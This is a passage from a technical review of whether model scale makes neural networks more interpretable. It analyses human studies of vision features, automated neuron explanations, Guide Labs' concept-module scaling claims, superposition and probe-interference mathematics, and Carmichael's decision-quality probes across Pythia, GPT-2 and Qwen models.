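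The main experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Participants saw examples of what activates a feature. Some then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active, and others described the feature in their own words. The study scored each description by how well it matched the images (plausibility) and how similar it was to other participants' descriptions of the same feature (agreement). The 377 participants whose data passed the quality checks gave about 13,400 responses.

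| Model | Training | Location score (chance is 50) | Plausibility (chance is 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
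| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, trained for general use. All of them were harder to understand than ViT-B, which is the same size, even though they classified images better. People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but those features had the lowest scores for location and agreement, so it isn't enough to ask people whether they understand a model.

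The study found that benchmark performance does not predict understandability, but it tested only six models, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. Understandability had correlations of −0.48 to −0.60 with classification accuracy and −0.54 to −0.77 with accuracy at labelling image regions. These results can't rule out that better models are harder to understand, although they give no sign that better models are easier to understand.

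Locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image, was the best predictor. The study measured it with

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where x contains the feature's strength at each of n pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of those strengths and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In an image of four pixels, H is 0 if the feature is equally strong at all of them, 0.59 if it is confined to two and 1 if it is confined to one. Across the six models, locality correlated at 0.91 with the location score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The first correlation may partly reflect the method, because a concentrated feature gives participants a clearer target to click on. That objection doesn't apply to agreement, which depends only on what people wrote.

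Only one pair of models in the study, ViT-S and ViT-B, differs mainly in size. Both were trained on labelled images, and ViT-B is twice as wide. ViT-B scored 5.7 points higher for location and slightly higher for agreement, while plausibility was nearly the same. This is modest evidence in favour of size, which the comparison across all six models obscures because their training methods differ. But one pair of models can't establish a trend, and the autoencoder for ViT-B also had twice as many features.

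### What carries over to language models

The vision studies show that a network can become larger and more accurate without its parts becoming easier to understand. They also show that the choice of test can reverse a ranking, which could happen in studies of any kind of model. They provide much less evidence about whether language models become easier or harder to understand as they grow. Zimmermann and colleagues' largest model has fewer parameters than the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million.

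Text models may also learn different kinds of features than image models do. A reply to the post on the valley describes a tiny network for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) as clean and easy to interpret. The commenter guesses that discrete inputs such as words and symbols lead networks to learn tidy algorithms, while image models need many parameters just to turn pixels into meaningful features. Locality has no exact equivalent in text. The nearest might be a feature that is active on a few tokens rather than throughout a passage, but neither vision study tested whether people find such features easier to understand.

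### Automatic explanations of neurons

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that their experiment with human participants would cost about $25,000 for all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units. At that price per unit, testing the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, would cost about $1.1 million.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 in place of human participants. GPT-4 received passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to, such as references to films and entertainment. It then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text. The explanation's score measured how well the predicted activations matched the real ones.

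Most explanations of neurons scored poorly, and scores were lower for larger GPT-2 models. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, suggests that neurons in later layers may be harder to explain. *Automated Interpretability*, an overview of such methods by Bau Lab, a university research group, describes the drop in scores with model size as steep.

Superposition could give a neuron a low score even if every feature it responds to were simple. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly and equally often to m unrelated features, each of them rare, and the explanation describes one of them perfectly. The correlation between predicted and real activations is then about 1/√m, or 0.71 for two features and 0.5 for four.

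One of Bills and colleagues' experiments supports this. In one layer, the neurons had an average score of 0.147. When the researchers searched the same layer for directions that were easy to explain, the directions they found averaged 0.718. So the layer contained directions that GPT-4 could describe well, but few of them matched single neurons. The decline across GPT-2 sizes shows that neurons became harder to explain, but larger models could still have contained more directions that were easy to describe.

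The scores also depend on the model that writes the explanations. More capable models scored higher on average, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. GPT-4 is now old, so the 2023 scores probably understate what automatic explanation could achieve today. A better explainer might raise the scores for every GPT-2 size without changing which size is easiest to explain.

### How much there is to explain

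Sparse autoencoders can help when neurons respond to several things, but larger models need larger autoencoders. An autoencoder with n features for activations of width d needs one matrix to compute the features and another to rebuild the activation, or about 2dn weights in total. With ten features per dimension, as in the 2026 vision study, it has about 20d² weights. A standard transformer layer has about 12d², so the autoencoder is larger than the layer whose output it describes.

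The number of features to read also grows with model size. At ten features per dimension in each layer, a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 would have about 1.3 million features, and one with 80 layers of width 8,192 would have about 6.6 million. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of features active at a time stayed the same. Even if a large model's features were as clear as a small model's, or clearer, a person would understand a smaller share of the large model for the same amount of work.

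A dictionary could have a low reconstruction error, meaning it rebuilds the activations accurately, even if its features make no sense to people.

### Models trained to use named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops language models designed for interpretability, makes the strongest claim that larger models are easier to understand. Its *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models separate human-understandable concepts more cleanly and learn them more reliably. The company measured this on its own models. Like weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, these models are trained differently from ordinary ones.

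Guide Labs first used language models to compile a library of 33,732 concepts and to label its training text with them. It then placed a concept module between the last transformer layer and the output matrix. The module splits the activation into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of one learned direction for each concept in the library. The second, û, is a weighted sum of about 100,000 further directions that the model learns without labels. The last, ε, is whatever the other two leave out. Because the output matrix is linear, the score of each possible token is the sum of one contribution from each part. A person can therefore see how much each named concept raised the score of a token such as "Japan".

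This breakdown is exact, but it covers only the final step. It does not show how the transformer's layers computed the concept's relevance, and those layers may be as hard to understand as any other model's.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* evaluates the module with four metrics. One of them, concept loss, measures how far the module's predicted concepts differ from the labels, so lower is better. A low loss means little without a baseline, because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. In a held-out test, Guide Labs' labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage on average. If that is typical, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same average probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. The company reports about 0.002 for its largest model, which on its own does not show that the module detects concepts well.

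Concept independence loss measures how strongly k̂ and û vary together, and lower is again better. It squares the covariances between their entries, which depend on the size of the entries as well as their correlation. Halving every entry in both k̂ and û would cut the loss to a sixteenth without changing the correlations. Some of the improvement with model size could therefore come from smaller entries.

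Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that passes through the two concept parts:

(|known| + |unlabelled|) / (|known| + |unlabelled| + |remainder|),

where each term is that part's contribution to the score. If the contributions are 5, −4 and 1 respectively, the metric is 0.9, even though the total score is only 2 and the remainder supplies half of it. The metric would also be high if nearly everything passed through the unlabelled directions, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person could explain in words.

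Of the four metrics, known concept alignment comes closest to measuring human understanding. For a sample of concepts, the evaluators take the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well these tokens match the concept's name. Training doesn't directly reward this match, so an improvement in this metric is more informative than an improvement in the others.

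Guide Labs ran a study with people, but it tested the concept library, not the models. Annotators saw words that are unusually common in passages with a given label. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of cases, and they rated the library's names slightly above names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). These results suggest that the labels are reasonable, but they provide no evidence on whether people find a large model easier to understand than a small one.

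### Fits and predictions

To measure the effect of scale, Guide Labs trained models of several sizes at four levels of compute, spanning three orders of magnitude. It did this both for standard models that predict the next token and for diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens. It then fitted each metric m to total training compute C:

m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β),

where e is the value that the metric approaches with unlimited compute, and A and β set how far away it starts and how quickly it gets there. All four metrics improved with compute in both groups of models, but the curves explained only 49 to 75 per cent of the variance between individual models.

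A second fit used the numbers of parameters and training tokens as separate variables, which raised this share to between 62 and 94 per cent. At equal compute, larger models trained on less text did better on concept loss and independence loss, but smaller models trained on more text did better on alignment, the metric closest to human understanding.

Guide Labs suggests that a larger model has more room to represent its concepts separately. This may be correct for these models, but the design of the experiment favours that result. The library contains the same 33,732 concepts at every size, so the concepts become less crowded as the model gets wider. The module accounts for about 89 per cent of all parameters in the smallest model and 4 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model. An ordinary model has no fixed list of concepts and may use extra capacity to learn more of them.

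The company also used the small models to predict the metrics of Steerling-8B, its diffusion model with 8 billion parameters.

| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
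| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Three of the predictions were close with either method. Guide Labs describes independence loss as better than predicted, which is true of the prediction from compute. The other method fits the small models better, but the measured loss was two and a half times what that method predicted. Steerling-8B was also trained on a different mix of text from the small models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

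The metrics did not improve steadily during Steerling-8B's training either. Alignment peaked in the first third of the main run and then declined, and independence loss rose sharply in the final third. Guide Labs attributes the rise to its training schedule, which gradually hid more of the text and relied less on the correct concept labels. When the researchers tried to steer a late version of the model with its own concepts, about a third of those they tried never became active, however strongly they added the corresponding direction. The late rise in independence loss had not appeared when the company tested the training recipe on models with 1 billion parameters.

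## Why extra capacity could make a property easier to read

The usual explanation for an effect of model size on legibility is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. The argument has several steps:

- A model stores each feature as a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of all the features active in the text.
- The model stores more features than the activation has dimensions, so their directions overlap.
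- When a probe reads one feature, the active features that overlap with it add an error, called interference.
- Directions overlap less in a wider activation.
- A probe therefore reads each feature more accurately in a wider model.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the number of features active at once grows more slowly than the width. There is less evidence for this assumption than for any of the steps in the argument.

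### The noise in a single reading

Let w₁ be the direction of the feature we want to read, and let w₂, w₃ and so on be the directions of k other features active in the same text. All the directions have length 1, and every active feature has strength 1. If f is 1 when the feature of interest is present and 0 when it is absent, the simplest reading multiplies the activation h by w₁:

w₁ · h = f + (w₁ · w₂ + w₁ · w₃ + …).

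The sum in brackets is the interference. If the directions are random, each overlap averages zero and has a variance of 1/d, because a unit vector's squared overlaps with d perpendicular axes add up to 1 and are equal on average. The k variances add up to k/d, so the error has a standard deviation of √(k/d).

With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe misreads the feature when the error exceeds 0.5 in the wrong direction. For roughly normal errors, this happens with probability Φ(−0.5/√(k/d)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

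| Width d | Other active features k | Standard deviation of the error | Share misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 0.44 | 13% |
| 1,024 | 100 | 0.31 | 5.5% |
| 2,048 | 100 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 4,096 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 4,096 | 283 | 0.26 | 2.9% |
| 4,096 | 800 | 0.44 | 13% |

In the first four rows, k stays at 100 and extra width removes almost all the errors. In the fifth row, k has grown with the square root of the width, which undoes part of the gain. In the last row, k has grown in proportion to the width, and the wider model is no easier to read than the narrow one.

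The total number of stored features doesn't appear in the formula, so a model could store a million features or a billion with the same average error, provided that only k others are active at a time. But if the feature being read were twice as strong, with the cut-off at 1, the error rate at width 512 would fall from 13 to 1.2 per cent. Extra width should therefore help most with weakly represented properties. Strong representation may be one reason why Kumar's probes for instructed deception were already nearly perfect at 1 billion parameters.

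The calculation also treats the other features as unrelated to the property. Extra width does not correct a probe that has learned a correlated feature, such as the format of test questions.

### What a fitted probe can gain

A linear probe can read a feature along a direction other than the feature's own. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give an example where the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap. A probe perpendicular to the "happy" direction reads "cat" without interference from "happy". They also construct sets of features in which each feature's direction is almost perpendicular to the probe that reads it. A property could therefore be stored linearly even when two accurate probes for it have almost unrelated weights, like the probes in the study of competing instructions.

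How much interference a probe can cancel depends on n, the number of different features that vary across the texts. If a random k of them are active in each text, the best linear probe has an error with a standard deviation of about

√(k × (1/d − 1/n))

when n is larger than d. When n is smaller than d, the probe can cancel the interference completely. With 100 of 2,000 features active, fitting reduces the error rate at width 512 from about 13 to about 9 per cent, and at width 4,096 it could remove all the errors. With a million features, fitting makes almost no difference. A fitted probe can thus look excellent on a narrow dataset and do much worse on varied text.

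*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), compares the two kinds of reading by their squared error. For n features of equal variance in evenly spread directions, the simple reading has n/d times the error of the best linear one, where d is the width. With a million features and a width of 4,096, its error would be about 244 times as large. But the best linear reading achieves its lower error entirely by shrinking every score by the same factor. This leaves the order of the examples unchanged, so both readings would have the same AUROC.

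### Whether features share dimensions

The success of linear probes and steering supports the idea that many features are directions. Shi and colleagues also cite evidence that some quantities in language models vary along curves and that some concepts span several dimensions. The argument still holds if some features aren't directions, as long as the property of interest is a direction and the other features add roughly random noise.

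The idea that features share dimensions owes much to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values f into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b),

where the columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of adjustable constants and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions. They arranged the directions in regular patterns, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

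Two rarely active features can share one dimension if they point in opposite directions. Suppose h = f₁ − f₂, and each feature is active 5 per cent of the time. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature exactly unless both are active, which gives an R² of 0.95. The best linear estimate from h has an R² of only 0.5, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear score does not prove that a feature is absent. The problem is smaller for yes-or-no properties, because a linear probe with a cut-off of 0.5 misreads the first feature only when both are active, in 0.25 per cent of cases.

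In a replication published with the original work, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the conditions for sharing depend strongly on the network's activation function. The toy models therefore show that sharing can lower a network's loss, but they don't establish how much sharing occurs in a language model.

The most direct evidence from language models concerns tokens. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as its direction. A model has to score more than 50,000 tokens using an activation with at most a few thousand entries, so these directions must overlap. It is less clear whether abstract properties in the middle layers overlap in the same way. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, like those that mixed truth and fame in the earlier example, are not enough to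 show this. Shi and colleagues point out that such neurons can also come from perpendicular features, or from training in networks with spare capacity.

### Whether overlap falls with width

Geometry sets a lower limit on overlap. However n unit vectors are arranged in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))],

which is about 1/√d when n is much larger than d. Random directions have typical overlaps of the same size. If a model spreads its features evenly, the average squared overlap should therefore be close to 1/d.

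Liu and colleagues found roughly this relationship in the output matrices of GPT-2, OPT, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In their toy models, the loss also fell as 1/d when features shared dimensions heavily. For the language models, they estimated that the size-dependent part of the loss falls as 1/d^0.91, so doubling the width would nearly halve it. This match is suggestive, but larger models are also deeper, and other causes could produce a similar exponent.

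The toy model's loss was also roughly proportional to the average number of active features. Together, the two results give a loss proportional to k/d, the same ratio as in the calculation above. Liu and colleagues normally kept the average number of active features at one while they changed the width, so their experiments don't test whether wider language models have more features active at once.

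Extra width may help some properties more than others. In the toy models, only about d²/2 features had overlaps near the minimum, and rarer features overlapped more. That would be about 131,000 features at width 512 and 8.4 million at width 4,096. A property too rare to be in this group in a narrow model could gain more from extra width than √(k/d) suggests.

However, models may not use their extra dimensions evenly. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) examined the MLPs of LLaMA-style models and found that widening them mostly added directions in which activations vary little. One of its measures, based on the participation ratio, estimates how many directions carry most of the variance. In the 130-million-parameter models, this number grew as the 0.60 power of width, so a layer eight times as wide would have only 3.5 times as many dominant directions. If features were spread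 as unevenly, going from 512 to 4,096 dimensions would be like going from 512 to about 1,800, and the error rate for k = 100 would fall to 1.7 per cent instead of 0.07 per cent. The paper measured the inner layers of MLPs, so its results may not apply to the activations that most probes read.

### How many features a layer can store

The formula √(k/d) gives an average over texts. Garg and colleagues asked for a stronger guarantee: how wide must a layer be for linear probes to read all n stored features with an error below ε in every text that has at most k active features? For a fixed ε, they proved that a width proportional to

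k² log n

is enough, and that a width proportional to (k²/log k) × log(n/k) is necessary when n is large enough. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with width, but the number active at once can't.

The k² comes from the worst possible text, in which all k overlaps have the same sign and the total error is k times the typical overlap. With random signs, the error would be only √k times the typical overlap. To keep the worst-case error below ε, each overlap must be below ε/k. Typical overlaps are about 1/√d, so the width d must be at least about k²/ε².

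Such a guarantee requires many dimensions. With 100 active features out of a million and ε = 0.5, the proof's construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions, more than the one million needed to give every feature its own. For a billion features, it needs only 3.3 million. But the average error rate with 100 active features was already 0.07 per cent at width 4,096. The bound therefore matters less for a probe's average accuracy than for its reliability against someone who searches for a text that fools it.

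Nonlinear decoding needs much less width than linear decoding. An older result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, shows that a width proportional to k log(n/k) is enough if the decoder can search for the smallest set of features that explains the activation. Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant and an activation function such as ReLU to a linear probe does not give this advantage, so a decoder needs more than one neuron per feature to get it.

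A model also has to compute an abstract property before storing it. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit that covers certain families of logical functions. If depth and numerical precision are fixed, a network of width d that can compute any function in such a family can produce at most on the order of d²/log d features. Increasing the width from 512 to 4,096 raises this limit by a factor of about 48. A better probe won't find a property that a small model lacks the capacity to compute.

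Some computed features can arise without training. The survey also reports that suitable random networks make the logical AND of every pair of features linearly readable, with an error that falls roughly as 1/√d, where d is the network's width. Probe accuracy can therefore rise with width even in an untrained network.

### Rare tasks that small models lose

Interference can also prevent a model from learning a feature in the first place. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, propose that small models lose rare tasks because updates for common ones overwrite them. They began with a mixture of 32 artificial regression tasks that share one encoder, the part of the network that turns inputs into features. Each task depends on its own set of features, and the importance of these features falls in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The value of learning a feature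 is

utility = frequency of its task × importance of the feature.

Huang and colleagues proved that the best encoder of width d keeps the d features with the highest utility. For example, suppose one task makes up 95 per cent of the data and another makes up 5 per cent. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's most important feature has a utility of 0.05. The best encoder of width 4 therefore keeps only features of the common task, while the best encoder of width 5 also keeps one from the rare task. In the experiments, wider networks did better on rare tasks, as predicted, and training for up to ten times as long did not improve the loss.

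One experiment tested how networks lose the rare task by repeatedly withholding it for a number of steps and then adding a large batch of examples, keeping its overall frequency the same. After each batch, the narrow networks briefly encoded the rare task, then lost it as training on the common tasks continued. Wide networks kept part of what they had learned and added to it at the next batch. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks, further training on them produces only weak updates, which don't disturb the features for the rare task.

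Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in examples of two invented tasks, comparison and modular addition, written with 100 randomly chosen tokens. The comparison task relied on a hidden order of these tokens. The examples appeared at rates from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks when examples were less frequent and also solved examples they had not seen. When the examples arrived in larger groups with longer gaps between them, the models learned less, even though the total number was the same.

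The hidden order also became easier to read in larger models. Huang and colleagues looked for it with linear regression on the 50 directions in which the activations vary most, so the regression had no more weights to adjust in wider models. At a fixed task frequency, the order appeared earlier in training in larger models. Its presence also correlated strongly with test accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the order became more legible because of the extra capacity itself or because of better performance.

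Huang and colleagues measured gradient interference, the effect of ordinary text on the weights used for the comparison task, in a set of neurons in the first MLP. A gradient is the direction in which a batch of text would change the weights. They compared the gradient for all 10,000 comparison examples with the gradient from the ordinary text in each batch. The cosine between the two was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model.

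These numbers are weaker evidence of overwriting than the experiment with longer gaps. A positive cosine means that, on average, ordinary text pushed the weights in the direction that helps the task. Wider models also have more weights per neuron, and cosines between random vectors are closer to zero when the vectors have more entries. The result shows that updates interfere less with each other in the larger model, but not that interference caused the smaller one to forget.

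If this account is right, size should matter most for properties that are rare in the training data. Almost every sentence provides evidence about grammar, but few passages describe a language model being tested. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a task may be more efficient than enlarging the model. If so, a small model trained on more examples of a property could represent it as well as a large one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is one of several and that they did not test larger models or models trained for unusually long.

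### How directions become consistent during training

A property can be easy to read in each context without having the same direction in all of them. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived exact equations for how these directions align as a simple network learns. They used objects with a shape and a colour, and measured

α = cosine between (red square − red circle) and (blue square − blue circle),

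where each name stands for the average activation of that class. When α is 1, shape has the same direction for both colours.

If a probe learns shape only from red objects, its error rate on blue objects is about Φ(−sα), where s is half the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, divided by the standard deviation of the noise along the probe's direction. With s = 2, the probe's error rate on blue objects is 2.3 per cent when α is 1 and 16 per cent when α is 0.5.

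In a two-layer network without nonlinear functions, α ends training at

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

The quantity νₓ measures how strongly the inputs depend on the particular combination of shape and colour, relative to shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the outputs the network learns to produce. If νₓ is 1 and ν_y is 1/9, α ends at 0.5. If either quantity is zero, α reaches 1.

Width does not appear in this formula, so a wider network of this kind would end training with the same alignment. Greater depth improves alignment, and the size of the starting weights limits how high alignment gets during training. Yang and colleagues extend the theory to nonlinear networks, but only in the limit of infinite width, so their result can't be used to predict how networks with 512 and 4,096 dimensions would differ. Larger language models are usually deeper as well as wider, so depth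 might partly explain why Marks and Tegmark found a common truth direction only in the larger Llama model. This is only a possibility, because transformers differ greatly from these networks.

### How extra capacity could make a property harder to read

A larger model can represent more features, which would increase k and therefore interference. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that larger models do learn more features, but rare ones add little interference because they are seldom active. Suppose a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, except that the most common features are always active. If 100 features are active on average when the model stores 100,000, storing 10 million would raise k only to about 145. At width 4,096, the error rate would rise from 0.07 to 0.4 per cent, still far below the 13 per cent at width 512. The larger model would lose the benefit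 of width only if it represented many more features of each ordinary text.

Finer distinctions are a more serious problem. As with the neurons for capital letters, a larger model might have separate directions for mistakes, lies, jokes and outdated facts where a small one has a single direction for false statements. If a property splits into r unrelated directions and each text activates one of them, a probe for the general property has to add up all r. This leaves the signal unchanged but raises the standard deviation of the interference to √(rk/d). With eight such directions and k = 100, the error rate at width 4,096 is 13 per cent again. The probe loses less accuracy if the directions share a component that it can use.

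The larger model might also store features in a form that linear probes can't read well. Nonlinear decoding allows more features to be active at a given width, so a network with enough layers to decode them could tolerate more overlap between them. Liu and colleagues found that toy models with stronger superposition had lower loss at the same width, and they suggest encouraging it to improve the performance of smaller models. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, more overlap would also make it harder to trace what happens inside a model.

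Liu and colleagues also observe that developers seem to have scaled models from about 70 to 700 billion parameters mainly by adding depth. Greater depth at a fixed width would give a model more layers in which to separate the features, but it would not reduce the interference that a linear probe encounters.

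## Whether capacity matters when task performance is equal

The hypothesis is that, of two models that perform equally well, the one with more capacity is more legible. The interference argument is a reason to expect this, since a wider activation can hold the same features with less overlap. This is hard to test because a larger model with the same training usually performs better. Matching their performance requires changing something else, such as the amount of training, which may also affect legibility.

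### Why a size trend is not a test

Let L be a probe's score, C the logarithm of the parameter count and P the model's performance. Within a model family,

change in L per unit of C = (effect of C when P is fixed) + (effect of P when C is fixed) × (change in P per unit of C).

The hypothesis concerns only the first term on the right, but a plot of probe scores against model size shows the sum. Suppose a tenfold increase in parameters raises a probe's AUROC by 0.05 and the model's accuracy by 10 percentage points. If each point of accuracy adds 0.005 to the AUROC at any size, performance explains the whole increase in AUROC. If each point adds only 0.002, capacity accounts for the remaining 0.03. The plot would look the same in both cases. Developers may also train larger models on more or better text, which adds another term.

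A regression on many models could in principle separate the effect of capacity from that of performance. But if size and performance are correlated at 0.95, the standard error of the capacity effect is 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. A study would need about ten times as many models to reach the same precision.

Two models that both solve a task perfectly can still differ in skill. A model that makes one error in 1,000 questions has a 61 per cent chance of answering 500 questions without a mistake, and a model that makes one error in a million will almost certainly do so. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much probability a model gave the correct answer. With two possible answers, a model is marked correct whether it gives the right one a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, although the losses are 0.67 and 0.01. A higher probe score in the larger model could therefore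 reflect greater skill.

### Three ways to make models comparable

One design compares models of different sizes at equal loss. A researcher can stop training the larger model when its loss reaches the smaller model's final value, though the larger model will then have seen less text. Researchers can also use artificial text generated by a known process. They can then calculate the lowest possible loss and train models of several sizes until all of them are close to it. Loss is an average, however, so two models with equal loss may still have different strengths, for example if one is better at code and the other at fiction.

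Researchers can instead match accuracy on the task that uses the property. This tests the hypothesis more directly, but it only works if accuracy is well above chance and well below 100 per cent. Testing the probe only on questions that both models answer correctly doesn't get around this requirement, because it selects questions that are easy for the weaker model.

Statistical control leaves the models as they are and removes from the probe's score whatever the model's output already reveals. If x is the probe's score, y the property and z some feature of the output, the partial correlation between x and y is

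(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

For example, if the probe's score correlates at 0.5 with the property and both correlate at 0.6 with the output feature, the partial correlation is only 0.22. This correction tests whether the activations contain information about the property that the output lacks. It compares examples within one model, so it doesn't make two models equally good at the task.

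### Decision quality after controlling for confidence

Carmichael used statistical control to study what he calls decision quality. For every token in a set of Wikipedia articles, he recorded the model's loss, its confidence (the highest probability it gave to any token) and the length of the activation vector. He then fitted a regression that predicts the loss from the other two:

predicted loss = a + b × confidence + c × activation length.

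The label is 1 if the actual loss is higher than predicted and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives "Japan" a probability of 0.9 after "The city of Tokyo is in", and gives an incorrect token 0.9 in another sentence. If the activations are equally long, the predicted loss is the same for both, perhaps 0.5. The actual losses might be 0.11 and 4, so the labels are 0 and 1. A linear probe learns to predict these labels from the activation, and its final score is the partial rank correlation between its output and the loss, controlling for confidence and activation length.

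In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the correction reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, it removed between 43.8 and 75.8 per cent of the signal. The average was 60.3 per cent, slightly more than in the other version of the paper.

Controlling for a model's confidence can reverse a comparison. Qwen 2.5 7B's correlation was well above GPT-2's at 0.650 before this correction, but fell below GPT-2's to 0.240 after it. The raw scores alone would have suggested that the larger model was more legible, although its lead came from information already available from its confidence. Also controlling for the entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, reduced the scores further, to 0.211 for GPT-2 and 0.103 for Qwen.

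Carmichael's most controlled comparison uses Pythia, whose models all learned from the same text with the same tokenizer. Each layer's attention module is divided into heads, which move information between tokens in parallel. For the last column of the table, he also trained a small network to predict the loss from the last layer's activations, then removed whatever the network could predict.

| Pythia model | Layers | Heads | Width | Score after controlling for confidence | Score after also controlling for the last layer |
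|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, duplicate texts removed | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

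The two smallest models have the highest scores. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scores less than half as high as the 1-billion-parameter one, although it is equally wide and predicts text better, with a perplexity of 18.4 compared with 20.6. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so the losses are about 2.91 and 3.03. No layer of the larger model gave a good score, and a probe with a hidden layer reached only 0.172 on test data.

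In two other families, the score hardly depends on size. The four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, scored between 0.288 and 0.296. Six Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, scored between 0.21 and 0.28, with no consistent trend as size increased. Unless the effects of capacity and performance cancel out, neither has much effect on how legibly models in these families represent decision quality.

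### Pythia models at equal perplexity

Carmichael also measured Pythia 1B and 1.4B at ten points during training. Pairing the points with the closest perplexities allows a comparison at equal loss, which isn't possible with the finished models.

| Perplexity of 1B | Perplexity of 1.4B | Score of 1B | Score of 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139.4 | 136.3 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 62.6 | 61.8 | 0.288 | 0.231 |
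| 41.0 | 40.3 | 0.226 | 0.254 |
| 32.3 | 30.4 | 0.242 | 0.156 |
| 25.1 | 25.4 | 0.252 | 0.123 |
| 22.9 | 22.5 | 0.257 | 0.113 |
| 20.6 | 20.6 | 0.246 | 0.214 |
| 20.4 | 20.6 | 0.206 | 0.214 |

The larger model has no consistent advantage, and it scores much lower when perplexity is between about 22 and 32. But at the best perplexity both models reached, the difference almost disappears. The last two rows use the same version of the larger model, which falls between two late versions of the smaller one. The larger model's score dropped to 0.106 only later, as its perplexity improved further. It had also seen less than half as much text when its perplexity was 20.6, about 134 billion tokens compared with 300 billion.

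The scores vary a lot during training. The smaller model's score rose from 0.206 to 0.246 over the last tenth of its training, and it had dipped to 0.134 when its perplexity was 27.8. Retraining the probe from different starting weights changes the scores much less (standard deviation at most 0.017). A comparison of two finished models therefore depends partly on when their training stopped.

### How far the Pythia result goes

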